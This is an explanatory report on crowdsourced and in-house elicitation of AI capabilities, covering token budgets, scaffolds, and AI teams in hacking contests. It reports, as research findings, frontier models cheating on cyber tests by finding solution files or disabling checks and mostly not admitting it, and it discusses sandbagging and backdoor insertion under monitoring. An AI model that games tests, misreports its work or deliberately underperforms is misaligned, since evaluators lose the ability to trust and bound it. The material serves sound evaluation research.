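# Crowdsourced elicitation as evidence of how much more an AI model can do than its test scores show

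## Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or break into a practice computer network. Separate tests measure what a model tends to do when left to itself. Developers and government institutes run capability evaluations before a model's release, partly to learn whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The score depends on the model, but also on how the testers word the instructions, which tools they attach, and how much text they let the model read and write before they stop it. When someone else works harder to get good results from the same model, the score often goes up.

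Researchers call this work elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training. In crowdsourced elicitation, many independent people or teams compete to get the best performance from the same models on the same tasks. Sometimes a sponsor offers a prize, called an elicitation bounty, for the best performance or for showing that a model can do a particular thing. A red-team crowd is a related arrangement in which many outsiders, usually paid by results, try to make a model break its rules.

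Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. If a test misses an ability, a developer can therefore apply weaker safeguards than its policy calls for.

### From a risk to a number

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps: specify a risk, build a proxy task, elicit the model's capabilities, and extrapolate. Its example is an AI programmer that the company developing it does not trust. The risk is the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that the model inserts into the company's code over a whole deployment. For the proxy task, researchers write software problems in which the model can try to insert a backdoor while monitors watch. To elicit the model's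 capabilities, a red team prompts it to carry out the most promising attacks. Finally, the researchers extrapolate from the proxy results to a conservative estimate of how many backdoors the model would insert in real use.

An argument that a model is safe because it fails proxy tasks can break down at any step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a proxy supports a safety argument only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A model that can reach the same end by a route nobody thought of might fail the proxy and still be dangerous. The paper also spells out a usually unstated assumption that if evaluators cannot get a model to do the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. That inference depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities.

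Redwood defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an *upper* bound on how badly a deployment could go. But elicitation gives the best performance the evaluators happened to get, which is a *lower* bound on what the model can do. To get from the lower bound to the upper one, evaluators need either an argument or a safety margin, which is a gap between the measured score and the danger threshold that allows for what the test missed.

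### What the score depends on

It helps to write the score as a function of everything that goes into it:

$$S(M, T, s, b, a, h)$$

Here $M$ is the model and $T$ is the set of tasks. The scaffold $s$ is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. The token budget $b$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write on one task. Access $a$ is what the evaluators can work with: the public product, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or the model's weights. The variable $h$ stands for human effort and skill.

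The baseline $B$ is the score under a stated default setup with little task-specific effort. Achievable capability $C$ is the best score that anyone could reach with the same model on the same tasks, given stated limits on budget, access and skill. The elicitation gap is $C - B$. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, warned of "elicitation gaps" in an example evaluation protocol (METR, 2024).

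People have to make decisions about a model before anyone has found $C$. If the evaluators' best score on the day of release is $E$, then $C - E$ is the elicitation overhang, the part of the model's capability that nobody has discovered yet and that others can elicit later without retraining it.

Some invented numbers show why $C$ needs its conditions attached. Take one model and 100 hacking tasks:

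| Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Public access, simple scaffold, 1 million tokens per task (the baseline) | 30 |
| Public access, best possible scaffold, 1 million tokens | 38 |
| Public access, best possible scaffold, 50 million tokens | 55 |
| Version without refusals, best possible scaffold, 50 million tokens | 70 |

The model's upper limit depends on who is using it. A member of the public with little money can get it to complete 38 tasks, a rich one 55, and a thief who has the weights and can train the refusals away at least 70. These limits exceed the model's test score by 8, 25 and at least 40 tasks. If the evaluators reached 50 before release, the overhang is 5 tasks for the rich customer and at least 20 for the thief. If they instead reached 65 using a version without refusals, there is no overhang for customers. For judging misuse, Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving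 evaluators fine-tuning access and models without safety training, while the public gets a monitored interface.

A larger token budget alone can greatly improve a model's test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that for the best current models, this length is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

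Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, is a borderline case of elicitation. It changes the weights, so if "the model" means the bare weights, it produces a different agent, as Mahran (2026) observes in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Evaluators still generally count it as elicitation. Anyone with the weights can do it, usually for less than 1 percent of the cost of the original training, according to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

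### Success and failure carry different weight

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failed run rules out only one of the many ways to attempt it. To show that the model can't do the task, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, scaffold and way of spending the budget that the stated limits allow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (AISI, 2025) makes a similar point about whole test suites, noting that a pass rate by itself doesn't show whether more engineering would have solved more tasks, or how much each extra unit of engineering would improve the result. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, accordingly treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

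If many different attempts fail and the score stops rising as the compute budget grows, a real limit becomes more likely. It is hard to say how much more likely, because the plateau may have another cause. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can produce the same pattern. A score that is still rising when the evaluators stop is easier to interpret, because it means the model could have done better.

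A success proves only that the model can do the task under the conditions of that run, and it may not do so reliably. Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, while others average over all attempts. A model that succeeds once in five attempts scores 100% on that task under the first rule and 20% under the second.

Some successes also don't show that a model has the capability being tested. The model may have guessed. METR's elicitation guidelines, which METR (2024) published alongside the protocol and described as informed guesses, list warning signs of this: scores on a ten-point task that vary widely (0, 9, 1, 2, 0, 8), or occasional passes on tasks that should be far too hard. The model may also have memorised the solution in training, or a bug in the scoring code may have accepted a wrong answer. Models can also pass without solving the task. NAAIMES's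 examples include models that look up benchmark answers online, find solution files left in the test environment, or disable the checks their code fails. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in an AISI test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Help from the human is the exception most relevant to contests, where skilled people spend days guiding a model. METR distinguishes eliciting an ability from supplying it by the kind of help the model needs. If a piece of general advice, pasted into the prompt for every task, fixes a failure, then the failure was superficial and the model has the ability. If the model needs a hint specific to one task, METR counts its failure without the hint as real. A success that depends on such hints shows what the human and the model can do together.

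### What one careful team adds to a baseline

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes how its researchers elicit a model's capabilities, using techniques that range from simple to elaborate. Evaluators can prompt the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They can give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or put it in a scaffold that makes it revise its work step by step. They can also have several copies of the model criticise one another.

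AISI's checklist has three parts. The scientific part asks researchers to establish an appropriate baseline first, then choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test answers from leaking into the preparation. Without a baseline, they cannot calculate how much the score rose. The second part asks them to write up results in a common format, including the techniques that did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat them. The third part, which AISI calls craftsmanship, asks them to fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try all the known prompting techniques. AISI concedes that norms for the intuitive side of this work are still evolving.

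A team that tries fifty prompts on a fixed set of questions and reports the best score may have found a prompt that happens to suit those questions. The score would then overstate how well the model does on new tasks, so it would no longer be a lower bound on the model's general capability. Building on AISI's protocol, NAAIMES suggests splitting the tasks three ways as a starting point: two to five tasks for initial exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent kept unseen until the final measurement.

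METR's guidelines also sort the remaining failures into three kinds. Some are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test. They should try to fix real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, in advance on practice tasks, and must otherwise leave them unfixed. Trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task makes performance on another kind worse, fall in between.

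### Three causes of a low score

When a model scores below what it can do, it is usually because the testers put in too little effort. They may have used a small budget, a clumsy scaffold, or a prompt that suits a different model, and more work fixes these problems.

Low scores caused by refusals and other safeguards need a different fix. A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on that task whether or not it could have written one. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's framework calls for a version with a negligible refusal rate on the relevant tests. Outsiders usually have only the public product, so their scores reflect both the model's abilities and the effect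 of its safeguards. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, and why.

The remaining cause is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms on a test, so more prompting may not help. Mahran proves that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator can draw could in principle imitate a weaker model exactly, and no test of behaviour alone would expose it. The proof assumes that the model can carry out the imitation, and does not show that any current model can. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or by assuming a conservative upper bound in place of the measured score.

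Redwood describes two behaviors that fall between these categories. A model may remain averse to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training. It may also imitate how a human would approach a problem when a nonhuman strategy would work better. Both behaviors make the score understate what the model can do, even though the model isn't scheming.

### Whose abilities the test has to bound

Redwood distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is *human-bounding* elicitation, which estimates how much a human adversary could extract from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The developer hires a red team to stand in for the adversary, so the comparison depends on labour and skill. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. The comparison holds for a deployment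 that stays fixed. But if the weights are public, researchers will keep finding better methods for years, and no developer can hire a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

*Generalization-bounding* elicitation is meant to estimate what a model might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that testing did not. The adversary here is the model, so comparing human skills doesn't help. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluators would need to get close to the "true limit" of the model's abilities, and they saw no way for evaluators to justify claiming they had.

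Crowdsourcing mainly helps with human-bounding elicitation, which estimates what people could get a model to do. Contestants with different skills and a reason to win are a fair stand-in for the people who might later misuse it. Crowds are poor evidence of what the model could do if it chose to, because if it holds back from every contestant, adding more contestants makes little difference.

In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, pointed out that nobody has a principled way to quantify how hard an evaluator tried. It compared the problem to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Developers search for jailbreaks before a release, and users then find new ones within hours or days. Apollo's point was part of a broader complaint about an "evals gap", by which it meant that existing evaluations were too few and too weak for the decisions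 that company policies and laws base on them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for the distance between what a model can do and what a naive tester sees, which is closer to the elicitation gap.

Tokens, at least, can be counted, and McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to plot capability against computing effort and specify the test protocol. Usual practice falls far short of this. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, but when Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that test AI models, they found that only 21.2 percent of full-text articles on reasoning models included whether that reasoning was on or off.

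Human ingenuity can't be measured in the same way. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, but accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large gain within a week. METR says that, ideally, someone would check the declaration afterwards by giving another team the model and letting it try to raise the score.

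## How far scores rise when one team works harder

Evaluators learn something new from a contest only if the contestants get more out of a model than one competent team would have alone. The baseline is therefore the elicitation gap that a single team can find. To measure that gap, a team has to keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the setup. The two most quoted examples, both from 2024 and about models that are now obsolete, only partly meet that condition.

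### Two early re-evaluations

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, 2024) gave language models small generated programs with known security flaws and asked for an input that would exploit each flaw. The prompt contained the whole source file and allowed a single reply with the answer and no reasoning. The models did badly, and the team concluded that the models in their current state were unlikely to change cyberattack or defence.

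Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran two groups of these tests with a scaffold they called Naptime. It gave the model up to 16 steps to browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and automatically checked whether each proposed exploit worked. They reported that the top score rose from 5 to 100 percent on buffer overflows, where an overlong input overwrites neighbouring memory, and from 24 to 76 percent on a more varied set of memory bugs.

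The first pair of numbers does concern one model, GPT-4 Turbo. The second apparently doesn't. The 76 percent is GPT-4 Turbo's, but Glazunov and Brand list that model's original score as 16 percent, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only other model from Meta's paper that they retested, as 14. The 24 percent presumably belongs to a model they left out. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo alone look like this:

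| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory bugs | Memory bugs, easy crash removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Same, with a crash detector, 1 attempt | – | 32% | 26% |
| Same, with a crash detector, 20 attempts | – | 42% | 32% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 20% | – | – |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the scaffold. One attempt with Naptime scored 71 percent, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored 20 percent, all partial credit. On the memory bugs, most of the single-attempt gain came from the crash detector, which makes memory errors show up reliably. Adding it to Meta's prompt doubled the score, and the rest of the scaffold added only 4 points. The scaffold had a large lead only when the model had many attempts. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some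 of the programs had an easy crash that the test designers had not intended. After they removed it, the 76 percent score fell to 55 percent.

The other example is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles whose solution reveals a secret string. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), the report on Palisade Research's hacking contests, cites it as a case where a published score of 40 percent rose to 92 percent after five weeks of elicitation. The report attributes both scores to GPT-4o. But according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which describes the five weeks of work, the 40 percent came from GPT-4, an older model.

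The tasks and the number of attempts changed too. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 challenges, most of which needed web resources that no longer existed, and gave their agent five attempts at each of the other 85. They also ran GPT-4o in a basic setup close to the original one, where it solved 26 of the 85 challenges (about 30 percent) in one attempt and 43 (50 percent) in ten. With the improved agent and five attempts, it solved 79. That is a gain of about 62 points over one attempt with the basic setup, larger than the quoted comparison suggests, and 42 points over ten attempts. The paper's headline score of 95 percent came from a setup in which a second model, o1-preview, wrote the plans.

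The rise came from several changes. Turtayev and colleagues removed parts of their best agent one at a time, without changing its models. The agent lost the most, eight challenges, when they went back to the benchmark's original way of reading the model's commands. It solved four fewer when limited to 10 turns instead of 30, and three fewer without the planning step. A more elaborate method that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better.

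Some of the improvement might not carry over to new tasks. The team developed its fixes from logs of runs on this benchmark and did not report testing them on unseen challenges. GPT models may have been trained on parts of the benchmark. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving the challenges, it got nine right, though seven of those were probably just easy.

### Larger token budgets

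By 2026 the easiest way to raise a score was often to let the model keep working. The most systematic measurement of this is the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI. They ran three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. They also included AISI's earlier results on two sets of cyber tasks, which covered some of the same models and some others. In total, the study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

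The team departed from usual practice in three ways. First, it gave each run a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the cyber tasks. Second, once a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part of its history, so that it could continue past the limit of what it can read at once. This technique is called context compaction. Third, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run, although a second model ended the run if it judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

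Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In the first, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the second, it was told whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. The cyber tasks used only the second condition.

The researchers credited a run with success from the moment it first produced a correct answer, which gives a curve $y(t)$ of average score against tokens used. To decide whether a curve had flattened by the time it reached the budget cap $c$, they looked at the last doubling:

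$$g = \frac{y(c) - y(c/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They counted the curve as flat if $g$ was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. The gains below are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions, measured from the largest budget that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget → cap | Average gain | At the cap |
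|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics, 12 tasks) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 points | newer models mostly still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 points | mostly flat |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 points | all six still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 points | mixed |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 points | all six flat |
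| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | cap 50M | – | all ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | cap 100M | – | three of five still rising |

The two large gains vary between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around each average, and the FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems. The small gains depend heavily on the baseline. Evaluators already give models millions of tokens on the two software benchmarks, so there was little left to gain. When AISI measured from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25 percent. HealthBench is the exception, because the models stopped improving before they had used 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help little unless a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

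Scores also depend on how a model's tokens are divided between attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench (with answers marked as either good or bad) and from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose by less than 3 points, probably because each attempt at those tasks needs a long run to make progress.

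### Help that a real user may not have

When a model is allowed to answer again, much of the gain can come from telling it whether its earlier answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25.2 points for models that were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points for models that weren't. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, this feedback made no statistically significant difference.

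Even the runs without feedback got some help from the answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the submitted answers was correct. A user who receives twelve different answers still has to pick one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

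How much this matters depends on the danger being tested for. Instant feedback is fairly realistic for hacking and software, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked and a programmer can run the code. Someone following a model's advice on a long laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks which step was wrong, so a score obtained with instant feedback could overstate how much the model would help with that kind of task.

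### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

Larger token budgets had the greatest effect on cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved with between 10 and 50 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points but required twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

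Even at the 50-million-token limit, a single run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when long runs are repeated over many tasks. To choose a budget, Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets, because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is good value, but evaluators trying to find a model's upper limit would have to go beyond it.

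AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where runs could use up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million. These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a protected company.

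Part of the progress on the ranges came from a change of model. The version of Mythos Preview that finished both of AISI's ranges was a newer checkpoint (a later save from training) than the one AISI had tested first. No model or checkpoint tested earlier had finished the second range. A gain between checkpoints is not evidence about elicitation, even if both have the same name.

AISI sometimes keeps a small budget on purpose. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold when estimating how long a task models can complete, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate the length. The six longest tasks would each take an expert around eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and solved all six every time without it. A low budget is reasonable for comparing models over time, as long as nobody reads the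 result as the most a model can do.

### Changing the scaffold

The budget studies kept the scaffold the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) instead compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, and used 53 questions from the easiest of GAIA's three levels and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

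The first scaffold was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the difference between the best and the worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points.

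| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting technical failures as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline gap of 28 points is between Opus 4.7's score of 56 percent with ReAct and its 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. It excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in how Anthropic's web-fetching tool reported errors. Starace planned 6,255 runs and completed 5,907, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level have some runs missing. If the crashed runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus halves. The 28-point figure is probably more accurate, since a crash is weak evidence about ability. But if crashes were more common on questions that need a lot of browsing, leaving them out would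 inflate the scores of the scaffolds that crashed most.

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace accepts that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, and the 28-point gap is one such comparison. The two scaffolds that shared tools had almost equal effects on Opus in the statistical model (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds, relative to ReAct), so better search might account for much of the gain. This hardly matters to a safety evaluator, because an attacker can change the tools too, but the result doesn't show that splitting a model into three roles raises the score by 28 points.

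Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A model that already plans at length on its own might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan. The smallest gaps in the table are weak evidence that one scaffold is better than another, because the best of three noisy scores will beat the worst even when the scaffolds are equally good.

More tool calls did not bring better scores. At the harder level, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against about 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds, and it recovered from its errors less often. Gemini with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate combination at that level, at 86 percent, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

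Scaffolds seem to affect safety scores less than capability scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Gringras that covered six frontier models in four configurations, with 62,808 data points, and found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. This is compatible with the rise in capability scores, because capability tests measure whether a model can finish a job, and tools and extra steps directly help with that. Many safety tests measure which of several things a model chooses to do or say, and a debugger or a search engine needn't affect that choice. Stable safety scores therefore don't show that the same model's capability scores are stable.

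### Three units for the gap

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks. A 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam does not mean the same thing as a 12-point gain on FrontierMath, and when a model has nearly solved a benchmark, its score has little room to rise.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a common currency in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training compute of a model to get the same improvement without the new technique. If $P(F)$ is the score of a plain model trained with compute $F$, and a technique lifts a model trained with $F_0$ to the score $s$, then the gain is the number $k$ for which

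$$P(kF_0) = s$$

They estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed improved scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. They based these estimates on published results for models from 2023 and earlier, and ran no new experiments. Calculating $k$ for a current model requires knowing how scores on the task rise with training compute, and developers rarely publish enough data to show this. Because $k$ also varies by task and the range of "five to twenty times" covers a collection of techniques, it can't be used to correct a particular test score.

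Task length, measured in hours of skilled human work, is easier to relate to real jobs. When AISI used a token budget 20 times larger on its cyber tasks, the length rose from roughly 2 to 14 hours, or about 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget matched around 13 months of progress, so an evaluator with the smaller budget would have been about a year behind one with the larger budget when testing the same model.

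Task length is a natural unit for budget effects because longer tasks use more tokens. In the tasks that AISI examined, an agent used thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. However, the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted. When AISI described its cyber suite earlier in 2026, the longest task was 12 hours and only six were around eight hours or longer.

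### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

The results went against Starace's registered prediction that elicitation would matter less as models improved. Within Anthropic's family, the gap at the easier level shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 13 for the next and 3 for the strongest. At the harder level, it was large for all three and largest for the strongest. Naptime had produced a similar pattern in 2024. With one attempt at the buffer overflows, its scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 2 to 71 percent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 1 to 4, because weaker models couldn't reliably chain the tool calls it required.

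The gap due to token budgets has been growing. AISI found that, across the past year's models, the trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues attributed the improvement between generations mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while savings in tokens were less consistent.

Other kinds of help are becoming less useful. On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting a budget into ten attempts, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run. Newer models also gained less from repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they were more often right the first time. These trends are only suggestive because they come from just six models.

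The results fit the view that elicitation matters little for tasks a model can already do without help or tasks far beyond it, and most for those in between. As models improve, the tasks where it matters most become harder. A team that keeps using the same benchmark will therefore see the gap close, even if it is as wide as ever on the tasks that would now be dangerous.

### Published scores from older models

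Published scores also trail the frontier because researchers often test old or cheap models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap in 12,668 academic papers, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. In the September 2026 version of their audit, the median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

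Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the size of the gap depends on an assumption. When the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The work in those papers may simply have been more careful, but the difference is large enough that the direction of the finding is much more certain than its size.

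This lag is separate from the elicitation gap, since it is a difference between models and doesn't measure how much more the tested one could have done. In practice the two get mixed up, as they did with InterCode-CTF. If contestants using a current model beat a score from one of these papers, part of the improvement comes from the newer model, and only rerunning that model in the old setup can separate that part from the effect of better elicitation.

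## Prize contests: AI teams in hacking competitions

In March 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, opened two online hacking competitions to AI agents. Outside teams could enter their own agents and win prizes. Petrov and Volkov published the results that May and proposed that safety organisations regularly pay elicitation bounties. The agents that took part are long obsolete, so their scores and ranks are only of historical interest.

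### The case for elicitation bounties

Petrov and Volkov started from the problem that evaluations can underestimate models, as Naptime and InterCode-CTF showed. Safety organisations usually elicit a model's capabilities in-house, so the result depends on one team's habits and mistakes. If many teams try independently, one team's bad scaffold lowers that team's rank but has little effect on the estimate.

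They also expected contests to be cheap. Organisers run hundreds of capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) every year and already write the challenges and recruit the players. A sponsor would only have to add prizes and some coordination for an AI track, and an established track might need no further money. Because people attempt the same challenges at the same time, the sponsor can report, for example, that an agent beat 90 percent of human teams, which means more to a policymaker than a benchmark score.

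Anthropic, which entered its Claude models in seven competitions in 2025, gives two more reasons. The challenges are new, so a model can't have seen the solutions in training. And in a contest of a few days, a team has time to improve the model's prompts and tools but not the model itself.

### AI vs. Humans

The AI vs. Humans contest ran for 48 hours from 14 March 2025 on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice, with 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. To make entry easy for AI teams, Palisade used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges (the latter involve working out what a compiled program does), which an agent can do entirely on its own computer. Palisade tested its own agent, React&Plan, on older challenges of the same style and set the difficulty so that AI should solve about half.

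Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of those were AI teams, including Palisade, which ran two agents.

| Agent | Solved | Rank | Top share of 403 registered | Top share of 158 scoring | Reported design effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19/20 | 20 | 5% | 13% | about 500 hours |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19/20 | 21 | 5% | 13% | off the shelf, with a CTF prompt |
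| FCT | 19/20 | 30 | 7% | 19% | – |
| Imperturbable | 19/20 | 33 | 8% | 21% | 17 hours |
| Cyagent | 18/20 | 34 | 8% | 22% | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14/20 | 65 | 16% | 41% | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14/20 | 66 | 16% | 42% | existing research agent |

CAI belongs to Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. A frontier developer entered FCT, evidently Anthropic, which reports the same score and rank for Claude. Hack The Box, the host, counts eight AI teams in *AI vs Human* (2025) and reports that five of them scored 19.

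The ranks among the leading agents mean very little, because four agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges and only speed separated them. By Hack The Box's count, 19 human teams solved all 20, so the highest place open to a team that missed one was 20th. Claude started 32 minutes late because the Anthropic researcher who was supposed to launch it was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that it would have been the top AI team if Claude had started on time.

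No agent solved the last challenge, which was also the hardest for people. Anthropic says about 14 percent of participating human teams solved it.

### Cyber Apocalypse

A week later Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest, and invited the AI teams from the first event. Only two AI teams took part, Alias Robotics and Palisade itself, with four agents between them. The contest had 62 challenges on a much wider range of topics. Of 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 solved at least one challenge.

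| Agent | Solved | Rank | Top share of 8,129 registered | Top share of 3,994 scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20/62 | 859 | 11% | 22% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5/62 | 2,496 | 31% | 62% |
| Palisade Aider | 3/62 | 2,953 | 36% | 74% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2/62 | 3,199 | 39% | 80% |

A team's percentile rank depends more here on whether it is measured against all registered teams or only those that solved at least one challenge. React&Plan solved two of the 62 challenges but finished in the top 40 percent of registered teams, because more than half of them solved none. Petrov and Volkov give both percentages for CAI, but their conclusion that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans" uses the more favorable one, which counts all registered teams.

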